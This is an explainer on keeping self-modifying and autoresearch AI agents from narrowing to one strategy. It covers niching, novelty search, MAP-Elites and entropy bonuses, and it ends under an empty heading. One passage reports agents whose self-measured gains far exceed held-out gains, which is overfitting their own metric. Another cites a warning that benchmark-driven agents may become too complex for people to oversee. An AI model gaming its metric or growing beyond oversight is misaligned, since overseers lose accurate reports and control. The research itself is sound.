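# Quality-diversity methods for keeping self-improving agents from converging on one strategy

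## How a self-improving agent narrows to one strategy

A self-modifying agent is an AI agent that edits its own code, prompts, memory or weights and then continues from the edited version. Most current examples are a language model inside a scaffold, which is the code, prompts and tools that turn the model into an agent. Most of these agents edit the scaffold but not the model. Only edits that raise a test score are kept, and over dozens or hundreds of rounds the agent gets better at its task.

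Sometimes the agent also gets stuck. Its early edits commit it to one way of working, later edits only refine that approach, and it never finds a better one. Researchers in evolutionary computation, the branch of computer science that develops solutions through mutation and selection, have worked on this problem for decades. Their remedies include quality-diversity methods, which search for a collection of candidates that differ from one another and are each good of their kind. Reinforcement learning, which trains a model by reward, has another remedy, the entropy bonus, a term in the training objective that rewards a model for spreading its probability over several choices.

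### The loop

In each round, the search picks a parent, the version of the agent to modify, from an archive of stored versions. A mutation operator then produces a new version from the parent. In classical evolutionary computation, the operator flips random bits or swaps random pieces of a program, but in self-improving agents it is usually a language model instructed to edit code. The search tests the new version, typically on a benchmark of tasks with checkable answers, and applies a rule to decide whether to add it to the archive. *Darwin Gödel Machine* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) describes a prominent example, a coding agent that reads the logs of its own benchmark runs, proposes a feature it lacks and adds it to its own code.

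Designs differ widely in which versions they keep. At one extreme, called hill climbing, the search keeps a single version and replaces it only when an edit scores higher. At the other, it keeps every version that still works and can return to any of them later. *Scaling Discovery Requires Forgetting* (2026) describes a move away from populations. Earlier systems sent the language model a fresh prompt for each proposal and kept variety in the population, while some newer ones have one coding agent run the whole loop in a single long session.

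Much of the recent evidence comes from these newer systems, called autoresearch agents. They edit a solution or a training script rather than themselves, so strictly they fall outside the definition above. But they follow the same four steps, so what narrows one loop can plausibly narrow the other. Self-modification adds a complication because the edited agent makes the next edit. If an edit inclines the agent toward one kind of change, that inclination becomes part of the mutation operator. In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) also made the procedure that proposes modifications editable, but they kept a fixed, human-designed rule for choosing parents in their main experiments.

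### Where variety disappears

A loop of this kind can lose variety in the model's own policy, meaning the probabilities with which it tries different things. *Failing to Explore* (2026) reports tests in which language models had a fixed number of queries to find the highest point of a hidden landscape. The models often committed early to a local peak and spent most of their remaining queries near it. Simple programs that explored first and refined afterwards did better. The close analysis of this behaviour used Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small model well behind the current frontier, so the pattern is more informative than the size of the effect.

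Memory can also narrow an agent to one strategy. An agent that carries notes from one attempt to the next tends to write down what worked, read it back, and do it again. *APEX* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2026) calls this exploration collapse. In a maze, the paper's note-keeping agent settled on a route worth 40 points and never found the cell worth 80 that an agent without memory sometimes reached.

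The population of agent versions can also narrow, and this kind of narrowing has been proved on a toy problem. *The Benefits of Population Diversity in Evolutionary Algorithms* (Sudholt, 2018) surveys results on this problem, which has two equally good solutions. A candidate is a string of n bits, and its score is the number of ones or the number of zeros, whichever is larger, so the all-ones string and the all-zeros string both score n. The search picks a parent uniformly at random and creates a child by flipping each bit with probability 1/n. The child replaces the worst member of the population if it scores at least as well as that member.

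Even under such mild pressure, once a candidate reaches one of the two equally good peaks, copies of it typically fill the population before any candidate on the other slope reaches the top. After that, the search can reach the second peak only through a mutation that flips all n bits at once, which has probability 1/nⁿ. If the population is small relative to the length of the string, the chance of finding both peaks within nⁿ⁻¹ steps tends to zero as n grows.

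Variety in one of these places does not make up for a lack of it in another. An archive of a hundred distinct agents is of limited use if they all call a model that suggests the same edit every time. A model that suggests many different ideas also helps little if a rule throws away each idea whose first attempt scores badly.

### Premature and justified convergence

Premature convergence is the loss of alternative strategies before the search has found a better one. In populations, Sudholt describes it as a collapse to near-identical candidates while much of the search space remains unexplored. Convergence is a problem only when it happens too early. An agent that has tried ten ways of fixing bugs and keeps to the best one has learned something, and a rule that forced it to return to the other nine would waste money.

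The two cases look alike from within a single run because the score is flat and the edits resemble one another in both, so telling them apart requires information from outside the run. In *Fork-and-Flush*, Cai, Ziakas and colleagues (2026) ran the same agent eight times on one programming task from the same starting state. After long plateaus, the runs' best scores ranged from 68.3 to 100.0, and considerable extra computing did not close the gaps. The run that stalled at 68.3 had therefore converged prematurely, since the same agent could reach a much better solution from the same starting state.

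Cai and colleagues also mapped the submissions using a language model's judgements of which ones took similar approaches. Submissions from the same run mostly stayed in one region of the map. Across five tasks, the maps agreed with 85% of held-out judgements, compared with 50% expected by chance. That agreement is decent, but the judgements still come from a language model, and the gaps in score are firmer evidence.

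*Beneath the Diff* (He, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) followed loops that edit training code and prompts on four language tasks for 500 iterations. The text of the edits stayed as varied as it had been at the start, but the number of distinct kinds of edit, grouped by what each was meant to accomplish, fell by 50 to 70%. A monitor that compared lines of code would have missed this narrowing, so "strategy" has to mean a distinct way of solving a task, not a variation in wording or parameters.

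By iteration 300, the gains measured by the loops themselves were 2.0 to 2.6 times the gains on held-out tests. This is evidence against the view that the agent had simply found the most useful edits and kept using them. It doesn't prove that the agent missed a better strategy, since an agent can overfit its own metric even when no better strategy exists. The eight diverging runs give more direct evidence on that question.

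### Deceptive problems and stepping stones

Losing a weak strategy matters more on problems where some steps toward a better one don't raise the score. *Abandoning Objectives* (Lehman and Stanley, 2011) calls a problem deceptive when a reasonable algorithm that follows the score is unlikely to reach the goal in reasonable time. Its example is the woven finger trap, which holds the fingers when they are pulled apart and releases them when they are pushed together, even though pushing seems to make matters worse. A candidate that scores poorly but leads to a better one later is called a stepping stone, and selection by score tends to discard it.

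They measured the effect with neural networks that steered simulated robots through a maze. The score was the robot's closeness to the goal when time ran out. In a moderately difficult maze, selection by score produced a solution in all 40 runs and random selection in 21. A harder maze had dead ends close to the goal, so a robot had to pass through positions with much lower scores to reach it. Selection by score solved this maze in 3 of 40 runs, and random selection in 4. The algorithm and its settings were the same in both mazes, but the score was useless as a guide in the harder one.

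Researchers disagree about how common deceptive problems are. Lehman and Stanley cite some who think the field has overrated deception and one, Darrell Whitley, who concluded that every challenging problem contains some of it. There is little evidence yet from agents that edit their own code. In the Darwin Gödel Machine, Zhang and colleagues found that two ancestors of their best agent, at iterations 4 and 56, scored lower than their own parents. These look like stepping stones, but benchmark scores are noisy, and a dip in a single run may be partly due to chance.

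### A worked example

Suppose that half of a population of coding agents starts with strategy A and half with strategy B. Strategy A rewrites a whole file to make any change and solves half of the benchmark, for a score of 0.50. Strategy B edits single lines with a tool that is still clumsy and scores 0.45, but a few more modifications would bring its descendants to 0.70. Each generation replaces the one before, and the search picks parents in proportion to their scores. Children inherit their parent's strategy and score until a descendant of B reaches 0.70.

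Goldberg and Deb, in *A Comparative Analysis of Selection Schemes Used in Genetic Algorithms*, solved this kind of case exactly. If strategy i has score fᵢ and starting share Pᵢ(0), its share after t generations is

$$P_i(t) = \frac{f_i^{\,t}\,P_i(0)}{\sum_j f_j^{\,t}\,P_j(0)}$$

With equal starting shares, the ratio of A to B after t generations is (0.50/0.45)ᵗ, so it grows by a factor of 1.11 each generation. A holds 74% of the population after 10 generations, about 89% after 20 and 99% after 44. The 0.70 has no effect because the formula uses only present scores. B declines at the same rate no matter how well its descendants would score.

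B therefore gets a limited number of tries, because its shares shrink fast enough to add up to a finite total. In a population of 20, that total is about 127 turns as a parent, however long the run continues. If each modification of a B agent has a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing the breakthrough, the search has roughly a 12% chance of finding it.

Proportional selection also favours the better agent less strongly than many other rules do. Goldberg and Deb also analysed tournaments, in which the search draws two candidates at random and copies the better one. B then leaves a copy only when both draws are B, so its share falls from 50% to 25%, then 6%, then 0.4% in three generations. The size of A's lead doesn't matter, so B would vanish just as quickly with a score of 0.499. A search that keeps only its best version drops B immediately, while an archive that never deletes anything slows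 the takeover because old B agents remain available as parents.

### Three causes

The example isolates one cause of narrowing, which is selection. Some strategies get more descendants than others, and the others eventually get none. Two other causes can produce the same flat curve, so the later evidence has to distinguish among the three.

A self-improving agent can narrow to one strategy because its mutation operator, a language model, favours some kinds of edits over others. He et al. observe that the model in their loops heavily favoured changes to the optimiser and the learning rate, and that the rule for accepting edits amplified this bias. The bias can also narrow the search without any selection. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had language models mutate programs repeatedly with no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the mutations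 returned to a program structure that had already appeared, while a classical random operator showed no comparable convergence.

The remaining cause is that, when the loop trains the model's weights, the reward favours what the agent already does. Training can reinforce only behaviour that the model produces, and a strategy that the model tries once in a thousand attempts has about a 6% chance of appearing in a batch of 64. In most batches it receives no reward, even if it would have scored highest, and it becomes less likely as the common strategies become more likely. Memory can have a similar effect without training, since the notes that guide the next attempt fill up with routines that have already succeeded.

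Whether a remedy can work depends on what causes the narrowing. An archive protects weak strategies from selection, but it doesn't help when the model generates the same edit for every parent. An entropy bonus changes the model's probabilities during training, so it can't help an agent like the Darwin Gödel Machine, whose underlying model stays frozen while the code around it changes.

Whether any of these methods prevents narrowing in agents that modify themselves is an empirical question, as is how much harm narrowing does. It may lower the final score, and it may also make agents less robust and harder to oversee. Sudholt notes that a population spread over several peaks copes better with noisy scores and recovers more easily when the best solution changes. An agent with a single strategy has no alternative to fall back on. In *The Darwin Gödel Machine*, its account of a system it helped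 build, Sakana AI warned that optimising for a benchmark alone could create agents too complicated for people to oversee by hand. Narrowing might make this worse by piling hundreds of refinements onto one design and leaving no simpler alternative to return to, or it might help by giving people fewer strategies to inspect.

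## How niching, novelty search and MAP-Elites keep alternatives alive

Strategy B died out in the worked example because selection compared all agents on one score. Older methods from evolutionary computation change that comparison. Niching methods reduce competition between dissimilar candidates, so a weaker kind can survive alongside a stronger one. Novelty search ignores the score and selects candidates that behave differently from earlier ones. MAP-Elites divides behaviours into cells and keeps the best candidate in each.

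A smaller version of the example shows how the methods differ. In a population of eight coding agents, six use strategy A and score 0.50 each, and two use strategy B and score 0.45 each. The distance between two agents is 0 if they share a strategy and 1 if they don't. Under plain proportional selection, the A agents have 3.0 of the population's 3.9 points, so their expected share of the next generation is about 77%, up from 75%.

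### Fitness sharing

Fitness sharing lowers the scores of candidates that resemble many others. John Holland introduced the idea, and David Goldberg and Jon Richardson improved it in 1987. Sareni and Krähenbühl (1998), in *Fitness Sharing and Niching Methods Revisited*, compare a niche to a habitat with finite resources that its animals have to share. The method divides each agent's score fᵢ by a niche count mᵢ, which adds up the agent's similarity to every member of the population, itself included:

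$$f'_i = \frac{f_i}{m_i}, \qquad m_i = \sum_{j=1}^{N} \mathrm{sh}(d_{ij}), \qquad \mathrm{sh}(d) = \begin{cases} 1-(d/\sigma)^{\alpha} & \text{if } d<\sigma \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The niche radius σ is the distance at which two agents stop counting as similar. The constant α, usually 1, sets how quickly similarity falls off before that point.

With a radius of 1, each A agent's score is divided by six, the number of A agents, and falls from 0.50 to 0.083. Each B agent's score is divided by two and falls from 0.45 to 0.225. Under proportional selection, each B agent is now almost three times as likely as each A agent to become a parent. This advantage shrinks as B spreads, and the shared scores are equal when A holds about 53% of the population and B about 47%. The expected split reaches those proportions in one generation, because the A agents' shared scores total 0.50 and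 the B agents' total 0.45, however many agents each group has.

Chance can still remove B. If the search draws eight parents independently at those odds, all eight are A agents about 0.6% of the time, and B is lost. Sareni and Krähenbühl measured how much the method of drawing parents matters on test functions with five peaks. They switched mutation off so that it couldn't restore lost variety. A scheme that spaces its draws evenly preserved the peaks best. Tournament selection failed to keep all five with a budget of 900 evaluations, which is closer to what a self-improving agent can run than the larger budgets common in this field.

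The radius is the main weakness. Sareni and Krähenbühl point out that choosing it requires knowing in advance how far apart the good solutions lie. In the example, a radius of 2 would make A and B count as half similar and shift the balance to 58% and 42%. At a radius of 10, they would count as 90% similar and B would die out again. If the radius is so small that every minor edit puts an agent outside its neighbours' radius, no agents share and the scores return to 0.50 and 0.45.

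A related method, clearing, lets the best members of each niche keep their full scores and sets all other scores to zero. With one winner per niche, one A agent would keep its score of 0.50, one B agent would keep its 0.45, and the other six agents would have no offspring.

### Crowding and islands

Crowding changes which candidate a newcomer replaces, but leaves the scores alone. In Kenneth De Jong's original version, the newcomer replaces the most similar member of a small random sample, which may not contain any agent like it. A sample of two agents has a 1 in 28 chance of containing both B agents, in which case a new A agent overwrites one of them. Samir Mahfoud's deterministic crowding removes this error. Two parents produce two children, the algorithm matches each child with the parent it resembles more, and the child replaces that parent only if it scores higher.

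In the example, the A children then compete with the A parents, and the B children with the B parents. The split stays at six to two, so deterministic crowding protects the minority without enlarging it.

That protection weakens when a language model edits one parent at a time. The child can be matched only with that parent, so the two compete even if the edit has changed the strategy. An edit that turned a B agent into an ordinary A agent would raise the score from 0.45 to 0.50, and the child would replace its parent. If the model's edits tend to produce A-like agents, crowding would let them replace the B agents one by one.

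Island models split the population without measuring similarity. The resulting groups evolve separately, and the search occasionally copies some of the best candidates from one group to its neighbours. Two B agents with an island to themselves face no competition from A. Once an A agent migrates in, ordinary selection resumes on that island and A starts to take over. Islands therefore delay the takeover, and the interval between migrations determines for how long. The delay also depends on how the search assigns agents to islands, because any split of the eight agents into two islands of four puts at least two A agents on each.

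### Novelty search

Lehman and Stanley (2008), in *Exploiting Open-Endedness to Solve Problems Through the Search for Novelty*, dropped the score from selection altogether. Their algorithm runs each new candidate, records what it did, and measures how far that behaviour lies from the most similar behaviours in the current population and in an archive. The novelty of candidate x is its mean distance to its k nearest neighbours:

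$$\rho(x) = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \mathrm{dist}(x, \mu_i)$$

where μᵢ is the i-th nearest neighbour. The most novel candidates become parents. A candidate whose novelty exceeds a threshold also enters the archive, which discourages the search from returning to places it has already visited. The search looks at the objective only to check whether a candidate has reached it.

With k = 3 and an empty archive, an A agent's three nearest neighbours are all A agents, so its novelty is 0. A B agent has one neighbour at distance 0 and two at distance 1, so its novelty is 0.67. B spreads, and it would spread just as fast with a score of 0.01. Once the population holds four agents of each kind, every agent has three identical neighbours and a novelty of 0. From then on, only a new strategy can have a novelty above 0, and the first agent to use one would have a novelty of 1.

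In *Abandoning Objectives*, Lehman and Stanley tested this rule in their moderate and hard robot mazes. They defined a robot's behaviour as its position when time ran out. The table gives the number of runs that solved each maze.

| Maze | Selection by novelty | Selection by score | Random selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate | 40 of 40 | 40 of 40 | 21 of 40 |
| Hard | 39 of 40 | 3 of 40 | 4 of 40 |
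| Hard, with two outer walls removed | 5 of 100 | 2 of 100 | – |

On the moderate maze, novelty search needed about a third as many evaluations as selection by score, 18,274 on average against 56,334. Selection by score keeps favoring robots that end in a dead end near the goal, but novelty search stops favoring them after a few have ended there, because the location is no longer novel.

The underlying algorithm, NEAT, already included a form of niching that groups neural networks by structure and reduces competition between the groups. Selection by score still failed on the hard maze, so protecting structurally different networks was not enough, presumably because they can all drive into the same dead end. The experiment didn't test niching separately.

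The bottom row of the table shows a case where novelty search performs poorly. With two walls missing, a robot could leave the maze and end up somewhere new just by changing its heading slightly. Learning to avoid a wall earned no more novelty than these small changes in heading. The difference between 5 and 2 solved runs in 100 is not statistically significant.

Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, write that novelty search works poorly in very large behaviour spaces. Lehman and Stanley's maze experiments suggest that size alone isn't the problem. When they recorded a robot's position 200 times per run, describing its behaviour with 400 numbers, novelty search still solved the enclosed hard maze without a significant slowdown. They suggest this worked because NEAT starts with small networks and adds parts gradually, so erratic behaviour that needs a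 complicated network comes late.

A language model that edits code has no such restriction, so it can write any number of programs that differ from one another and accomplish nothing. Pure novelty search over agents would probably perform more as it did in the maze without walls than in the enclosed one, unless the measure of behaviour ignored useless differences.

### Novelty with local competition

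One way to discourage useless variety is to restore the score but compare it only among similar candidates. Lehman and Stanley (2011) did this in *Evolving a Diversity of Creatures through Novelty Search and Local Competition*, using simulated creatures scored on how far they travelled. Their algorithm finds each creature's 15 nearest neighbours by height, mass and number of moving joints. The creature's novelty is its mean distance from these neighbours, and the algorithm also counts how many of them it outperforms. Novelty and this count are separate objectives, along with a third that favours uncommon genome sizes. One creature ranks above another only if it is at least as good on every objective and better on at least one.

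They compared four setups over 15 runs each:

- Novelty alone produced varied bodies, and in typical runs none of them could move effectively.
- The score alone usually converged on one body plan.
- Novelty combined with an ordinary global score found the creature that travelled farthest, though it too usually settled on one body plan.
- Novelty with local competition often kept worm-like, one-legged and four-legged creatures in the same population, and it came closest to the best known performance for each body type.

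In this experiment, local competition kept several kinds of creature, but its best creature was significantly worse than the third setup's. It was not significantly worse than the best creature produced by selecting on the score alone.

The number of neighbours determines how local the competition is. In the eight-agent example with k = 3, a B agent's neighbours are one B agent and two A agents. A B agent that improves from 0.45 to 0.46 beats only one of its three neighbours, while an A agent that improves from 0.50 to 0.51 beats all three. Mouret and Clune raise this objection in general terms, noting that early in a run, before the archive fills up, a candidate's nearest neighbours may be quite unlike it.

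### MAP-Elites

MAP-Elites replaces the moving neighbourhood with fixed cells. Before the search starts, someone has to choose a behaviour descriptor b(x), the measured features that decide which candidates count as different, and divide its range into cells. For a robot, the features might be height and weight. The search then proceeds as follows:

1. It generates some random candidates, measures the features and score of each, and places each in its cell. If several land in the same cell, only the best stays.
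2. It picks one of the stored candidates at random, without regard to score, and mutates it.
3. It measures the features and score of the new candidate.
4. It stores the new candidate if the matching cell is empty or holds a lower score, and discards the previous occupant. Otherwise it discards the new candidate.
5. It returns to step 2 until the budget runs out.

At any moment, each occupied cell c therefore holds the best candidate that the search has found there:

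$$E(c) = \arg\max_{x \,:\, b(x)=c} f(x)$$

where x ranges over all the candidates tested so far. A mediocre candidate survives as long as nothing better turns up in its own cell, however well the rest of the grid is doing.

If the descriptor is the strategy itself, the example has two cells. MAP-Elites keeps one A agent with 0.50 and one B agent with 0.45, drops the other six, and picks each survivor as the parent half the time. Under proportional selection, B had a 12% chance of the one-in-a-thousand breakthrough before its turns ran out. Under MAP-Elites, B keeps getting turns, so its chance rises to 39% after 1,000 modifications, about 500 of them to B, and to 92% after 5,000. A descendant that reaches 0.70 replaces its B ancestor and leaves the A agent in place.

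This advantage shrinks as the number of cells grows. Suppose the grid has 144 occupied cells and only one holds a B agent. After 5,000 modifications, B has had about 35 turns and a 3% chance of the breakthrough, which is lower than under plain proportional selection. Other cells may contain useful stepping stones of their own, but a search limited to a few hundred edits can't develop all of them.

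Mouret and Clune compared MAP-Elites with random sampling, a conventional evolutionary algorithm, and novelty search with local competition. They ran each method 20 times, with equal numbers of evaluations, to find small neural networks that recognise patterns on an eight-pixel retina. MAP-Elites did better on all four measures, including the score of the single best network, which was the only measure the conventional algorithm was designed to maximise. When they traced the ancestry of four strong networks, the lines often passed through distant parts of the grid, as one would expect if networks in one cell serve as stepping stones to networks in another.

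They called the paper a preliminary draft and planned to redo every experiment before final publication. They also suspected that the task was deceptive, and deceptive tasks favour methods that preserve variety. The result is good evidence that MAP-Elites can beat selection by score, but we can't infer much from it about how often that happens.

### Choosing a behaviour descriptor

So far, the algorithms have been able to tell A from B because the example labeled each agent. Suppose the descriptor is code length instead, and all eight agents have the same number of lines, so they all map to one cell of the grid. An A agent replaces any B agent in that cell, and a B agent that arrives later can't get in, so MAP-Elites becomes hill climbing. The other methods would also fail if they measured distance by code length, because every distance would be 0. Fitness sharing would divide all eight scores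 by eight, and every agent would have a novelty of 0.

The opposite error is just as easy to make. If comments and helper functions give the six A agents six different lengths, they fill six cells, and the grid looks diverse even though all six agents use the same strategy.

Lehman and Stanley tested how well novelty search works with less precise descriptors. They laid grids of 24 different resolutions over the hard maze and treated all robots that ended in the same square as identical. Only four of the 960 novelty search runs failed to solve the maze within 500,000 evaluations. Even with the worst grid, which had 16 squares, the search needed only about three times as many evaluations as it did with exact positions.

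When they then described each robot by its score (its distance from the goal), novelty search solved the maze in only 11 of 40 runs. This descriptor takes many values, but it treats a robot in a dead end and one on the correct path as the same whenever they are equally far from the goal. A coarse map of the maze merges only neighbouring positions, which usually lead to the same places. Code length is more like the score than the map, because programs with nothing else in common can have the same number of lines.

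### Grids and islands in program search

Several recent systems that use language models to evolve programs combine islands with MAP-Elites grids, and many of the grids' descriptors are properties of the code. Like autoresearch agents, these systems don't edit themselves, but a self-modifying agent could use the same kind of archive.

*RankEvolve* (Nian, Park and colleagues, 2026) evolves ranking formulas for text search using a system built on OpenEvolve, an open-source version of Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve. The system has three islands, each with a grid of 12 by 12 cells. One axis is code length and the other is edit distance from the rest of the population, meaning how much text would have to change to turn one program into another. A new program enters a cell if the cell is empty or the program scores higher than the occupant. Every 20 steps, the top 15% of each island's programs migrate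 to the neighbouring islands.

The three grids have 432 cells between them, but the longer of the two runs lasted only 300 steps and produced one new program per step, so it couldn't have filled them even if every program had landed in a different cell. The archive mostly stored programs without making them compete when they were spread across the cells. Code length and edit distance determined which programs competed when they clustered together.

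Neither feature follows strategy closely. Renaming every variable in a program produces a large edit distance without changing the strategy, while changing one line can switch an agent from rewriting whole files to editing single lines. Edit distance from the population also depends on which programs are present, so a program's recorded distance may become outdated as near-copies are added, unless the system measures it again. Nian and colleagues call the grid crucial for avoiding local optima. The evolved formulas beat their starting points on text collections not used in the search, but that result doesn't separate the grid's contribution from that of the model, the prompts or the islands.

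*LoongFlow* (Wan, Dai and colleagues, 2025) used a ring of islands whose grids combine code length with cyclomatic complexity, a count of the independent paths through a program. Cyclomatic complexity at least reflects structure, since it separates a program with many branches from a straight sequence of steps, but it can't distinguish two unrelated algorithms with similar numbers of branches. The ablations removed the planning and summarising modules and varied how the system writes code, but kept the grids and islands, so they don't show what either contributes.

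LoongFlow also changes how the search picks parents. Its probability of choosing program i, with score Rᵢ, is

$$P(i) = \frac{e^{R_i/\tau}}{\sum_j e^{R_j/\tau}}$$

The temperature τ rises as the archive becomes less varied and falls as it becomes more varied. With one A agent and one B agent in the archive, a temperature of 0.01 gives A over 99% of the turns, and a temperature of 0.5 gives it about 52%. Unlike the entropy bonus in reinforcement learning, the rule redistributes turns among stored programs without changing the model's weights. It has the same descriptor problem, because if the system measures variety by how programs spread over the grid, six A agents of different lengths would lower the temperature when the search needs alternatives.

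One strategy can also spread through the prompt. Nian and colleagues show the model the parent, four of the best programs and four random ones, all from the same island. *MadEvolve*, which Kvasiuk, Li and colleagues (2026) applied to Bitcoin trading, includes in the prompt the best program found anywhere, other strong programs and some structurally different ones. Such examples let the model combine good ideas from separate lines, but they may also encourage it to rewrite a B agent to resemble the leading A agent, even though the archive keeps them apart. If every prompt includes the global best, the islands are less isolated than their migration schedule suggests.

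Crude descriptors take almost no compute and don't require a theory of what a strategy is, and large changes in approach often do change a program's length or structure. Any division into cells also slows a takeover, but the delay is short when the descriptor is unrelated to strategy. Suppose that A agents always outscore B agents, and that new agents land at random in one of ten cells. Each new A agent then has a one-in-ten chance of replacing a given B agent, and a B agent can never replace an A agent.

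Evidence from agent loops also counts against text-based measures. He and colleagues found a collapse in which the kinds of edit narrowed but the wording didn't. A grid based on edit distance could still look diverse throughout such a collapse. Code length and complexity may still be useful in some tasks, but a designer who relies on them should check that programs in different cells work differently.

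### Learned and judged descriptors

A descriptor based on what an agent does would reflect its strategy more closely. For a coding agent, it might record which tools the agent calls or what share of a file it rewrites in each change. The share rewritten would immediately distinguish A from B. But someone has to know beforehand that this feature matters, and a self-improving agent may develop a strategy that differs in a way nobody thought to measure.

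An algorithm called AURORA learns the features instead. It trains an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input and then reconstructs it, on records of what robots sensed and did. AURORA uses the compressed version as the descriptor and retrains the network as the search finds new behaviours. Coiffard, Templier and Cully (2025), in *Overcoming Deceptiveness in Fitness Optimization with Unsupervised Quality-Diversity*, identify a bias in this process. The network learns its features from early, mostly poor solutions, so it may confine a later and truly different behaviour to a small region of the map. A learned descriptor can therefore contribute to premature convergence.

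Their remedy has two parts. At regular intervals, the search deletes all but a random 5% of its solutions, always keeping the best one, to refresh the network's training data. They also train the network to place solutions close together when their scores are similar and further apart when they differ. On four simulated robot tasks, the combined method beat all the conventional optimisers they tested. It matched the best quality-diversity method with hand-made features, and in some cases beat it by up to 34%.

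Emphasising scores is somewhat risky for problems like the eight-agent example, where two different strategies score 0.50 and 0.45, because training would move their descriptors closer together. In the maze experiments, a descriptor made only of the score did badly. AURORA's network still receives the full record of behaviour, which should reduce the risk. The robot results don't show whether the same approach would work on a coding agent's logs, which are mostly text.

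A language model can also assign candidates to cells. *DÉJÀQ* (Röpke, Coward and colleagues, 2026) used MAP-Elites to build a changing set of mathematics problems for training a model. Another language model sorted the starting problems by setting, such as economic, environmental or scientific. The score favoured problems that the model in training solved sometimes but not reliably, and that model also produced new problems by rewriting existing ones.

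One example from Röpke and colleagues shows how such a grid can separate problems that need the same reasoning and group problems that don't. The original problem asks how long a fog bank takes to cover a city 72 miles across. One rewrite turns the city into an experimental field 72 kilometres across and keeps every other number, so the reasoning and the answer, 2,048 minutes, are unchanged. It still goes into the scientific cell as a different kind of problem. Another rewrite makes the fog slow down as it advances, which requires new reasoning and changes the answer to 384 minutes. It stays in the environmental cell and has to compete with the original. Sorting by setting made sense for Röpke and colleagues because they wanted training problems from many contexts, but an archive meant to preserve ways of reasoning would need to sort by reasoning instead.

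It might be better to ask the judge which approach an agent takes. Cai and colleagues had some success mapping submissions by similarity of approach. But in MAP-Elites, a single mistake can do lasting damage. If the judge files one A agent in twenty under B, the first misfiled agent, with a score of 0.50, permanently replaces the real B agent. On average that would happen after about 20 new A agents. Keeping several agents in each cell, or keeping replaced agents in a separate archive, would make such an error recoverable.

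## Theory and training runs: when an entropy bonus prevents collapse

Niching and MAP-Elites protect strategies that a model has already proposed. When a loop also trains the model's weights, reward can make a strategy so unlikely that the model stops proposing it. An entropy bonus can prevent this collapse if it is strong enough, but it often preserves variety in wording rather than strategy.

### Policy entropy and the bonus

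A language model writes one token at a time, where a token is a word or part of a word. It draws each token from a probability distribution over its vocabulary, and the entropy of that distribution is

$$H_t = -\sum_{v} \pi(v \mid s_t)\,\log \pi(v \mid s_t)$$

where π(v | sₜ) is the probability of token v given the text sₜ so far. With natural logarithms, an even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, a 90/10 choice has 0.33, and a certain choice has 0. Policy entropy is the average over all positions in the model's responses to the training questions. Entropy collapse is a rapid fall of this average toward zero.

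An entropy bonus adds policy entropy to the training objective, weighted by a coefficient γ:

$$J = \mathbb{E}[\text{reward}] + \gamma\,H$$

If a policy makes a single choice among options with fixed rewards rᵢ, the best policy under this objective chooses option i with probability proportional to exp(rᵢ/γ). LoongFlow's rule for picking parents has the same form, with the temperature in place of γ. With strategies A and B from the earlier examples, which score 0.50 and 0.45, the best policy would choose A 73% of the time and B 27% at γ = 0.05, and A 99.3% and B 0.7% at γ = 0.01. Without the bonus, it would always choose A. In this idealised case, the best policy still chooses B sometimes at any positive γ, though rarely when γ is small.

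### Why reward training lowers entropy

Much of the recent work uses group relative policy optimization (GRPO). For each question, GRPO samples a group of answers and scores them. An answer's advantage is its score minus the group's mean score, divided by the group's standard deviation. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and answers with a negative advantage less likely.

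Reinforcing a token usually lowers entropy if the token is common and raises it if the token is rare. *Flexible Entropy Control in RLVR from a Gradient-Preserving Perspective* (Chen, Shi and colleagues, 2026) derives that the dividing line is approximately where the token's surprise, −log π, equals the current entropy. In the 90/10 choice, the entropy is 0.33, and the surprise is 0.11 for the common token and 2.30 for the rare one. The model samples the common token nine times as often, but each rare sample moves the probabilities further. If both tokens earn the same reward, the two effects cancel on average, to a first approximation. If the common token earns more, entropy falls. According to *Revisiting Entropy in Reinforcement Learning for Large Reasoning Models* (2025), earlier theoretical work traced most of the collapse to such tokens, which have both high probability and high advantage.

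Huang, Yan and colleagues (2026) show in *A Distribution-Matching Perspective on LLM Training Algorithms* that entropy tends to fall even when rewards are equal. They trained models repeatedly on their own samples and gave every response the same reward, so no response had an advantage on average. If a 50/50 policy drifts by chance to 60/40 or 40/60, the average probability is still 50%, but entropy falls from 0.69 to 0.67 in either case. These small losses add up over many steps. Entropy fell even when every reward was −1, which one might expect to flatten the distribution. A population of eight agents can similarly lose its two B agents by an unlucky draw.

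A fall in entropy doesn't always mean that useful variety has gone. Huang and colleagues split the entropy over whole responses into parts:

$$H = h(\rho) + \rho H^{+} + (1-\rho)H^{-}$$

Here ρ is the model's accuracy, H⁺ is the entropy among correct responses, H⁻ is the entropy among wrong ones, and h(ρ) is at most 0.69. In their runs, wrong responses usually had several times the entropy of correct ones. If H⁻ were 60 and H⁺ were 20, raising accuracy from 30% to 60% would lower total entropy from 48.6 to 36.7 without removing any variety among correct responses. A monitor that tracks only total entropy can't distinguish this from the loss of a good strategy.

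### The 2025 entropy law

Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Entropy Mechanism of Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning Language Models*, gave the problem much of its current shape. They trained eleven open models from four families with three reinforcement learning algorithms and no entropy control. After 200 steps, about a twelfth of the training, entropy had fallen by 73% and the models had made 76% of their eventual gains. A simple curve fitted the relation between performance R and entropy H:

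$$R = -a\,e^{H} + b$$

with a and b fitted to the data. On this curve a model pays for performance with entropy, and when the entropy runs out, performance stops at b − a. There is a mechanical reason to expect a ceiling, too. Chen and colleagues cite a result by Shen that the size of the training gradient can't exceed twice the policy entropy, so a collapsed model barely learns from further reward.

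The curve shows a correlation between entropy and accuracy. Wrong responses are more varied, so a model that gives fewer of them has lower entropy anyway. Huang and colleagues offer this as a partial explanation for the correlation, but they note that it can't account for the loss of diversity that other researchers have measured.

To prevent collapse, Cui and colleagues limited updates on the tokens that contribute most to it, rather than adding an entropy bonus. verl's *Recipe* page for the method reports average gains over GRPO of 2.0% for a 7-billion-parameter model and 6.4% for a 32-billion-parameter model.

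### Why a fixed coefficient often fails

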